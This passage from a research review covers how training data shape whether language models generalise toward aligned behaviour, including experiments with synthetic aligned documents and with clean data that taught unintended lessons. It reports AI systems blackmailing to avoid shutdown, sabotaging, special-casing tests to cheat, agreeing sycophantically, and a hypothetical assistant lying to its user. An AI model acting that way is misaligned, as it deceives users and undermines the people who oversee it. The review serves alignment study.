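- For the filtered corpus, they removed documents that matched a list of terms, such as the names of AI companies and fictional machines like HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including many harmless documents.
- A third corpus combined the unfiltered text with synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly.
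- A fourth combined it with synthetic documents about AIs behaving well. In both cases, the synthetic text made up about 1% of the total.

The researchers measured behaviour with 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals in the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned action always offered something useful for many different goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

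Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions using articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 using a textbook. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article and podcast questions, with an average of 2,815 aligned documents per question. They were written as research papers, news stories, lectures and fiction, and often explained why the AI rejected the other action. The researchers deliberately wrote no documents to match the textbook questions.

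The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. It also shows results on the article questions after further training, with and without a prompt telling the model to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Pretraining data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Further trained, no such prompt | Further trained, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
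| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, with misaligned examples | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, with aligned examples | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Filtered, with aligned examples | 4% | 4% | 16% | 7% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing writing about AI. Doing both gave the lowest rates in the base models, but filtering's advantage largely disappeared after further training. The researchers concluded that the small gain didn't justify the effort of filtering a large corpus and the risk of losing useful text. The filtered model had seen almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations, so it had little basis for recognising why an action might be dangerous.

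The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is the best evidence that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions. But the same AI wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same kinds of risk, so the textbook questions test transfer to new examples of familiar problems, which is easier than transfer to a new kind of problem.

The team also tried two other kinds of synthetic text, public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion and stories about a virtuous character with a special name. Both produced much smaller improvements than the targeted documents. This may be because the stories used many tokens on plot and scenery, but the researchers also suggest that the targeted documents may have had a large effect mainly because they resembled the test questions.

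The starting figure of 45% is close to the 50% that a model would score by choosing between the two options at random. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because every question appeared in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, so part of its score may reflect answers that ignored the content. Chance can't explain all the results, however, because adding misaligned examples late in training raised the rate to 74%.

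### Timing, further training and cost

The researchers also tried adding the synthetic text later. Some models received about 500 million tokens of it in midtraining only. Others received the same amount in a final stage of one billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Both used less than a tenth of the synthetic text in the full runs. These are the rates on the article questions, without the prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless:

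| When the examples appeared | Aligned examples: base | Aligned examples: further trained | Misaligned examples: base | Misaligned examples: further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| Final stage only | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

Documents added late in training changed the base models most. This makes the method practical, because developers can test new documents without repeating the whole pretraining run. After further training, though, adding aligned examples only in midtraining had reduced the rate from 35% to 24%, while adding them throughout had reduced it to 13%. The difference was smaller when the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

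Including misaligned examples throughout the base model's training raised its misalignment rate by only six points on the article questions and had no effect on the textbook questions. After further training, this model was less misaligned than the one trained without them. These results don't fit a simple theory in which behaviour follows the proportions in the data. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. They have no clear explanation for why this model's misalignment fell early in midtraining, even though it was still receiving misaligned documents.

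The further training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two recorded answers. Its safety examples mainly covered dangerous or toxic requests rather than deception and power-seeking, which may be why the rate for the model with aligned examples rose from 9% to 13%. Neither stage rewarded the model for answers it generated, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would persist through the reinforcement learning that leading models undergo.

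When the team trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, the models' rates stayed roughly the same. In an earlier, smaller version of the study, similar training had made several models behave like their base versions again. The newer result is more encouraging, but because the two results disagree, it is hard to say when an improvement will last. Aligned pretraining data did not consistently protect the models when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmful advice in a narrow area.

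General ability fell modestly. On seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, the average score fell from 49% to 45% when the training data included aligned examples throughout, and to 47% when the examples came late in training. Some individual scores fell further, for example from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Part of these differences may be due to chance, because the team had the resources for only one run of each kind.

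OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, open models of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the misaligned action on 17% and 15% of the article questions after their full training. These rates were close to the 13% of the model trained with aligned examples, although neither OLMo model had trained on these synthetic documents. The OLMo models were also much more capable and had different later training, so the comparison isn't controlled. But it suggests that adding these documents may not be the only way to reach a low rate of misaligned choices on this test.

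Each test question takes one turn and asks for a choice between two stated actions, whereas a deployed agent has to notice its options and may work for hours. *Alignment Pretraining* acknowledges that its models weren't capable enough for more realistic tests. The answers also don't show which goal a model has learned. A model that learned to support human oversight would choose the aligned action on these questions, but so would one that learned to prefer whichever option resembles the approved choice in its training documents.

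### Documents about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues used much larger models and more realistic tests. Each of their fictional scenarios gives a model tools, a goal and a harmful way to pursue it. In the blackmail scenario, the model reads emails showing that an employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In others, it could pursue its goal by sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

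Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models, all of which Anthropic had pretrained before publishing the scenarios. The researchers trained the models further to predict text in documents written by language models, a step similar to midtraining. They then fine-tuned the models on a small, general set of conversations to make them act as chat assistants.

Some documents explained Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Others were stories about AIs acting in line with it. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 stories in which an AI showed good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and staying calm, reduced misbehaviour by a factor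 of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone.

This seems to conflict with the weak results from fiction in *Alignment Pretraining*. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories described the character's reasoning and inner life, so either difference could matter. Anthropic's researchers are unsure whether the stories need these psychological themes or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work.

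They also tried a more direct approach, supervised fine-tuning on examples of the right behaviour. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of situations much like the tests and kept only those in which the assistant resisted temptation. Training on these reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

Changing how the answers were written helped much more. The researchers gave the model extra instructions while it generated the transcripts, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The resulting answers contained more explicit ethical reasoning, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Increasing the dataset from roughly 30 million to 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

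Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations about users' dilemmas worked just as well. In each conversation, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant never faced the temptation itself and used no tools. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

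These experiments support the case for high-quality data, but they show that "high-quality" has to mean more than "free of bad behaviour". The examples that worked best gave reasons for the action, which may help a model apply the same principles elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues don't have a complete explanation of why this works. The model learns the reasons only as text to predict, so a good explanation in its answer doesn't prove that the same reasoning caused its action.

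The researchers applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a Haiku-sized model, using tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, to find out whether the improvements would last. One version had received only general fine-tuning. The other three had trained on documents about the constitution and then on different sets of conversations. The advantage from the constitutional documents persisted, and the models continued to improve.

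In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the reinforcement learning tasks. The tools were useless for the tasks, but behaviour on the temptation tests improved faster with these additions. Anthropic's researchers don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards if its other training encouraged this.

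Anthropic has also tried a related method, Model Spec Midtraining, on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, according to a commenter in an online discussion of the work by Kutasov and colleagues. The researchers taught the models various toy values to see how learning a value in one setting affected answers to loosely related questions.

The improved behaviour may be partly tied to a particular character. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models still answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think, and even the finished Claude Opus 4.5 did so.

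Two of Anthropic's released models had nearly identical blackmail rates but generalised very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on scenarios resembling the temptation tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% without that training. In situations far from the ones in Sonnet's training, Sonnet misbehaved far more often than Opus, a difference the researchers could detect only by testing the models on other situations. They say their tests can't yet rule out scenarios in which even Opus would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

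## Cases the training data do not settle

Two models that fit their training data perfectly can still behave differently in unfamiliar situations, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. A perfect fit determines a model's behaviour only in contexts that occur in the data, so its behaviour elsewhere depends on which of many equally good solutions training happened to find.

### The weight of a rare context

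The KL divergence, the part of the loss that depends on the model, is an average over contexts. Let c stand for all the text before the next token, and p(c) for how often that text occurs in the data. For a single prediction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{c} p(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

The average loss weights each context by its frequency. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except in one context in a billion, where it gives the correct token a probability of about two in a billion instead of nearly 1. The mistake adds about 20 nats to the loss each time it occurs, but only 0.00000002 nats to the average. The 0.01 nats that a model loses by misbehaving 1% of the time despite flawless data is half a million times as much.

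Training can still teach a model to handle rare contexts. If a context occurs once per billion tokens, a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains about 10,000 instances of it, and each one produces a large gradient while the model still gets it wrong. But the average loss is almost the same whether or not the model has learned the right response. If a context never occurs in the training data, its probability p(c) is zero, so the model's behaviour there has no effect on the loss.

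In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a case that the training data do not settle, using a very small language. Every training text was a run of a's followed by the same number of b's. The texts therefore obeyed two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and an a never follows a b. A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it can't occur in the data, but a model could still obey the first rule by adding two b's.

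The researchers trained a transformer, the usual kind of network for language models, and gave it such prompts. It made the numbers match in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained network never did. They then trained two more versions, adding a loss term that encouraged the matching rule on these prompts in one and discouraged it in the other. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates. Since the prediction loss did not depend on how a model completed these prompts, the researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias.

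They also prove a related result for contexts that are extremely rare but do occur. A model can be almost indistinguishable from the data distribution in KL divergence and still lack a useful property that the distribution has, such as picking up a new task from examples in a prompt. The proof shows that such a model exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

### The imitator and the brake light

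In imitation learning, a model learns to predict what a demonstrator does in each recorded situation. This resembles pretraining, with actions in place of tokens, and involves no reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), begins with a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians.

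The wrong rule can fit the training data very well. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second, the driver brakes for three seconds in every minute, and the light in each picture shows what the driver was doing one picture earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" then fails twice a minute, once when the driver starts braking and once when the driver releases the brake. It is right for 598 of the 600 pictures, or 99.7%. But when a network that learned this rule drives the car itself, it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

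The demonstrations are flawless, and they contain evidence against the rule in the moments when the driver starts and stops braking. A perfect predictor would use that evidence, but these moments are rare, so a network can have a low loss without having learned from them. If the light came on soon enough to appear in the same picture as the driver's decision, the rule would fit every picture.

In both control tasks and video games, de Haan and colleagues found that adding the previous action to an imitator's input made it perform worse or need many more demonstrations. In Pong, the imitator with this extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when it played.

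They also cite a driving simulator experiment in which an imitator that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that could not, with a perplexity of 0.83 compared with 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove only about half as far as the other and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where human demonstrators look to guide an imitator, still describes this kind of confusion as a common problem.

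It is debatable whether the driving network has the wrong goal or has lost its competence. A little retraining might make it brake for pedestrians, in which case Shah and colleagues would call it capable. Its behaviour also fits a different goal, which is to keep doing whatever the car is already doing. Still, a network that never brakes seems more like an incompetent driver than a skilled one with a different goal.

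### Many models with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new examples from the training distribution. The paper distinguishes this from cases in which the data favour a misleading clue. In one such case, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in that dataset, so any model that predicted it accurately would tend to use them. When a process is underspecified, models trained in the same way can have different faults, and some may have none.

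One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, β could be 0.3 and D ten days, in which case about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak. But β could also be 0.7 and D two days, which gives a peak of about 4.5%. In the researchers' simulations, models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The predicted peak depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting.

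They found similar differences in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. They pretrained it five times on the same text, changing only the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting parameters. They then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between their judgements about occupations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A model that did not use gender stereotypes would have a correlation near zero.

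Accuracy was only weakly related to reliance on stereotypes, so choosing the most accurate model wouldn't have solved the problem. The models also differed before fine-tuning. On a test of stereotypes in the five pretrained models, the gap between the best and worst was larger than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. Chance can therefore determine how strongly a model relies on a pattern that its main test doesn't measure. This isn't a case of clean data producing bad behaviour, though, because BERT's training text contains many stereotypes.

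### When the simpler solution wins

Chance is only part of the explanation, because training also systematically favours some solutions. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that patterns in the data shape a model's internal structure, and that this structure determines how the model generalises. They consider the possibility that training favours a simple but misaligned solution over a more complicated aligned one, even though the aligned one fits the data better.

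Their argument uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks. It treats learning as Bayesian inference, in which each solution has a probability that changes as examples arrive. After n examples, the cost of a solution is approximately:

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n$$

Here ℓ is the solution's average loss, and λ measures its complexity. The solution with the lower cost is more probable. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so the more accurate solution wins eventually, but the simpler one can win for a long time first. Suppose the aligned solution has a λ that is 100 higher. The point at which it becomes more probable depends on how much better it predicts:

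| Advantage of the aligned solution in average loss (nats) | Examples needed before it becomes more probable |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.4 million |
| 0.00001 | 190 million |
| 0.00000002 | 130 billion |

The last row uses the loss from the one-in-a-billion context. If the two solutions differ only in such rare cases, the simpler one can remain more probable even after a lot of training, although the aligned one fits the data better. If they differ only in cases that never occur in the training data, no number of examples will make the aligned one more probable than the simpler one.

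The value of 100 is only an illustration, because nobody knows how complex an aligned solution in a large language model would be. The theory describes Bayesian inference, which ordinary training may not follow closely. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment in which training did move from a simpler solution to a more complicated one, as the theory suggests, but the simpler solution generalised and the more complicated one had memorised the training tasks. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the intended behaviour is the simpler one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect human values to be complicated, with many exceptions and fine distinctions, so they fear that shortcuts will often be simpler.

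### Errors about facts seen once

Models can also make errors in familiar contexts, for example when giving a stranger's birthday that appears only once in the corpus. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* explains why the error rate should be close to the share of facts that appear only once. The argument applies to any arbitrary fact, such as who ate what for lunch.

Imagine taking one document at random out of a large collection in which each document states one such fact. The fact will be missing from the rest only if it appears once in the whole collection. The share of facts that appear once is therefore a good estimate of how often the next document will state a fact that is new to the model. If that share is 20%, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. But it has no way to tell which of them are true, and plausible false statements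 about lunches vastly outnumber true ones. Almost all of that 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training documents:

$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300 \times \text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of documents. This version of the bound assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues note that a model would make no errors if it always answered "I don't know" or only repeated its error-free training documents. Such a model would not be a good model of the language, though.

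These errors do not show that the model has the wrong goal. No prompt or small adjustment could make it produce a fact it has no information about, so it isn't capable of the task in Shah and colleagues' sense. The errors can also occur in situations that aren't new.

A model's failure to say "I don't know" is harder to classify. Developers could probably train it to do so fairly quickly, since Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about its uncertainty. Suppose developers wanted honesty and trained a model only on honest documents. Those documents would mostly cover things their writers knew, so "write what an informed person would write" and "write only what you know" would fit them almost equally well. A model that followed the first rule would state invented facts with confidence.

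### Whether more varied data would help

If the problem is ambiguity, developers can try to remove it with more varied data. This worked in Monster Gridworld, a simple game in which Shah and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning. An agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no points.

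Agents that trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was useful throughout. In longer episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents that trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the game without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents that had trained on the full 200 steps. Training on a wider range of situations corrected the goal without any change to the scoring.

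Collecting more data does not guarantee the right kind of variety. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three models that had learned to control robots by imitation from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. In a simulator, they told the models to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, a task that appears only in another part. This is much closer to goal misgeneralisation than the car that never brakes, because the models competently performed a recognisable task other than the one they were given.

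Xing and colleagues attribute the failure to the makeup of the collection, in which different laboratories recorded different tasks in different rooms. The models could therefore predict the task from the appearance of the scene and ignore the instruction. In a test on a real robot, the researchers fine-tuned a model on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and demonstrations of a second instruction filmed from another. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction.

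They measure the problem by how much an irrelevant factor, such as the viewpoint, reveals about a relevant one, such as the position of an object. For two sub-collections with no viewpoints or positions in common, this measure is:

$$\frac{4}{C + 4}$$

C is the total variety of viewpoints and positions within the two sub-collections, in bits. If each sub-collection has only one viewpoint and one position, C is 0 and the measure is 1, its maximum. With 16 equally common viewpoints and 16 equally common positions in each, C is 16 and the measure falls to 0.2. But each viewpoint still occurs in only one sub-collection, so it determines which positions are possible. If both sub-collections contained the same viewpoints and positions in the same proportions, the viewpoint would give no information about the position.

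Xing and colleagues therefore recommend varying the factors independently and making sub-collections overlap. By their measures, ordinary image and image-caption datasets are much more varied than the robot data, and their sub-collections overlap much more. Web text may have the same advantage. Synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs could lose that advantage if they all share a recognisable style, since a model could learn to behave well only when a text has that style.

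### When the missing data arrive late

Dearnaley's plan relies on fine-tuning for quick tests of corrected data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, give a reason to doubt that fine-tuning can always supply what a model did not learn in pretraining. They trained small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data did not include the cities' coordinates, so the models had to infer the geography from these statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on a new task involving angles, using only sets of cities that were entirely inside or entirely outside the Americas, and tested them on sets that combined the two.

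Training 278 models that differed only in their random seeds gave final pretraining losses within 5% of one another, but accuracies on the mixed sets ranging from 7% to 50%. The median model answered 89% of unmixed questions correctly, so most had learned the new task well where they had examples. Choosing the models with the lowest loss hardly helped, since only two of the best 27 were among the 15 that generalised well.

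In another version, no pretraining statement connected a city in the Americas with a city elsewhere. Yang and Park later fine-tuned the models on all seven original tasks with cities from both groups, but accuracy on angle questions that mixed the groups still reached only about 11%, no better than for models that had failed to generalise. This was a failure of competence rather than a wrong goal, and the models were small and trained on a synthetic world. But the result suggests that developers may need to include the right variety from the start, and that passing a test on examples like those used in fine-tuning doesn't show that the model has been repaired.

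### Whether more capable models would help

Another reply, which has some support, is that more capable models will extrapolate better. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models of several sizes and measured how much their predictions differed between seeds. After an early period of agreement, the predictions diverged. They later converged again in larger models but never did in the smallest. Larger models' predictions therefore depend less on the seed, at least in ordinary text. But agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, so scale may help least where data are scarce, and models that agree can still be wrong.

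A model can learn to predict accurately without finding the underlying rule or generalising as intended. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately. When the researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. A specialised model of orbits is limited evidence about large language models, which are also trained on physics textbooks.

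A model can also know what a user wants and not act on it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule social events for a user, Alice, before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, it knows that she would prefer a video call, but it books a restaurant anyway and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. A more capable assistant would predict her wishes more accurately, but it might also lie to her more persuasively.

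A model trained on a large part of the internet would probably not make this mistake, because its training data would include many examples of people changing their plans to suit a friend. The best argument for the optimistic view is that knowledge from the rest of the corpus can settle questions that a narrow dataset leaves open. This argument depends on the model applying that knowledge to its own behaviour as an assistant, and not only to its descriptions of other people.

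### Situations nobody has met

Shah and colleagues call a feature of the world "fixed" if it stayed the same throughout training. Their examples include the absence of a pandemic or a major world war. Text has an advantage over a video game because people can write about events before they happen. In 2018, developers could have added stories about assistants in a pandemic to a corpus, but only if they had thought of it. Even in image classification, people often fail to include the variety that turns out to matter. Covering every combination of circumstances is also impossible, since just 30 features that can each be present or absent give more than a billion combinations.

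Data can sometimes settle a case nobody has observed. In the epidemic example, doctors could find out long before the peak how long patients stay infectious. If the answer is ten days, the growth rate implies that β is 0.3 and that the peak will be about 30%. When Yang and Park gave models the true coordinates of every city throughout training, accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Coordinates assigned to the wrong cities gave no improvement. In both cases, people already knew the structure of the problem and could supply the missing information. There is no comparable set of equations for good behaviour. Documents that explain the reasons for an action may come closest, but a model still has to work out what those reasons imply in a new situation, and the data may not settle that either.

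Developers could instead try to detect the ambiguity and ask someone to resolve it. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to represent many hypotheses about which inputs influence the demonstrator. They then looked for situations where the hypotheses led to different actions, and asked the demonstrator what to do there. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the demonstrator about situations the imitator reaches.

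A deployed system could do something similar by keeping several models that fit the data and deferring to a person when they disagree. Shah and colleagues warn that a system requiring unanimity might stop too often, and that averaging the models' answers would make the result depend on each model's initial weight. Deferring also requires a person who knows the right answer. If a moral problem is new to everyone, people may have to decide what they want before any document can record it.

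## Experiments in which acceptable data taught an unintended lesson

A model can learn the wrong lesson from training data in which every example is correct, if the examples fit more than one lesson. Several teams have produced this result in language models using supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Most of their models were chat assistants that had already gone through other kinds of training. The experiments therefore show how a small amount of predictive training can change a finished model, but they are weaker evidence about pretraining.

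### Correct answers that taught agreement

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, on conversations about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In each conversation, the user proposed a correct solution and asked whether it was right. The assistant praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the steps correctly.

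After this training, the model tended to agree with users whose solutions were wrong, both on these problems and on other tasks. A reviewer would have found no errors in the conversations. But because the users in them were always right, "check the user's answer" and "tell users they are right" produced the same responses, just as "get the coin" and "go right" produced the same behaviour in CoinRun. The direct remedy is to add conversations in which the assistant corrects a mistaken user, and the researchers used a model trained on such data as a comparison.

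In a second experiment, they trained Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. In the test, they reversed this pattern, and the model was less accurate than one trained on reviews without the pattern. Here too, they created the problem by choosing which correct examples to include.

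### Honest answers from a model told to cheat

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which had the wrong expected result. A program could pass every test only by treating that case specially, which the researchers counted as cheating. They created their training data in three steps:

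1. They told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, kept only honest ones and checked the results with a second model and by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They removed the instruction to cheat and fine-tuned the original model on what remained.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original. Training on honest solutions with the instruction left in reduced cheating.

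Each solution began with a passage of reasoning. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one was incorrect. In one example, the model considered adding a special condition to get around the wrong result, then decided to write the correct program. Azarbal and her co-authors conclude that training on this kind of reasoning encouraged cheating, even though every final answer was honest.

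A model that predicted these examples perfectly would never cheat, so the training must have stopped well short of perfect prediction. A commenter suggested that the model's way of reasoning was easier to change than its tendency to act on its reasoning. Suppose the original model considers cheating on 10% of problems and goes through with it half the time, so that it cheats on 5% of them. If training makes it consider cheating on 30% of problems but only reduces how often it goes through with it to 30%, it will cheat on 9% of problems. If the original model had instead considered cheating on 90% of problems and gone through with it half the time, training it to the same end point would have reduced its cheating from 45% to 9%.

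The results from other models fit this explanation. The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often from the start. In every model, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it. Fine-tuning on the answers alone would test the explanation more directly, but the post reports no such experiment. The post covers only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

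As the post points out, this was not goal misgeneralisation in the usual sense, because the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. The result is still a warning about selecting data by outcome, since the instructions that produced the answers continued to affect the model after the researchers had deleted those instructions.

Kutasov and colleagues used a similar effect to improve behaviour. They generated transcripts with extra instructions about rules and openness, then deleted the instructions before training.

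### Harmless tastes and old bird names

The best-known experiments of this kind used bad data from a narrow domain. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became misaligned on unrelated subjects, for example by expressing hostility to humans. Fine-tuning on similar but secure code did not have this effect. A curator could have prevented the problem by filtering out the insecure code.

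Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, produced the same kind of misalignment with data that contained nothing harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular answers to questions about taste in art, music and similar subjects. In one example, the assistant was asked what music it liked and named out-of-tune recorder solos. As a control, they trained another model on popular preferences.

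They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, and had a separate model rate the answers for alignment. The model trained on unpopular tastes gave a noticeable number of misaligned answers, while the control did not become misaligned. GPT-4.1 mini and the open model Qwen2.5-32B showed a smaller effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the odd answers as signs of bad intent and moves away from its usual helpful persona. An earlier result by Betley and colleagues supports the idea that intent matters. When they changed the insecure code examples so that users requested the code for educational purposes, the model did not become broadly misaligned, even though the code was just as insecure.

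Training on harmless facts can also change a model's persona. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues report in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that the model adopted a broad 19th-century persona and that the effect was much weaker in open models. A filter for toxic or false statements would be unlikely to remove these names.

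### Preferences passed on through numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes how one model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Tan and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with GPT-4.1. They told the model to love owls, had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned another copy on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model answered "owl" about 10% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy did so 25% of the time.

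A possible explanation is that an instruction to love owls also makes certain unrelated tokens slightly more likely, so they appear more often in the lists. Training on the lists would then make "owl" more likely. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. The preference did not spread when they added a prompt about owls to the training examples, even one telling the model to hate owls. It still spread when the prompt was about loving birds in general.

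Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passes from one model to the other only if both started from the same parameters. This limits the risk from text written by unrelated models, but developers often use one version of a model to write training data for another. Reading the lists would not reveal the preference, so a content filter has nothing to remove.

Subliminal learning can't fully explain the programming experiment, because the examples also affected models other than the one that wrote them and included explicit reasoning about the tests.

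### What the examples have in common

In most of these experiments, the model seems to have learned something that would explain the examples as a group, such as a user who is always right or a writer from the 19th century. Bayesian inference shows how this can happen even if each example reveals very little. Let A and B be two explanations for a series of examples x₁ to xₙ:

$$\frac{P(A \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)}{P(B \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid A)}{P(x_i \mid B)}$$

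Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the answers come from a pleasant assistant rather than someone who enjoys being contrary. If the contrary person is three times as likely to give each unpopular opinion, one example reduces the odds only to 333 to 1. After six examples, the odds are nearly even. After ten, they are about 59 to 1 in favour of the contrary person.

A reviewer could correctly judge each of these answers harmless and still miss the harm in the whole set, which comes from repetition. Quality scores for single documents therefore can't show that a dataset is safe. A curator also needs to know which features occur together, what is missing and how the documents were produced.

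The calculation is idealised, and it fits subliminal learning less well because the pattern there depends on the parameters the two models share, not on anything a reader would recognise as an explanation.

A model can also learn several explanations at once and switch between them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built such a model from Gemma 3 1B Instruct in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They labelled the same multiple-choice questions either A or B and wrote answers for two characters. "Alice" answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and "Bob" did the reverse. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,500 of these transcripts, the model answered as each character about half the time.

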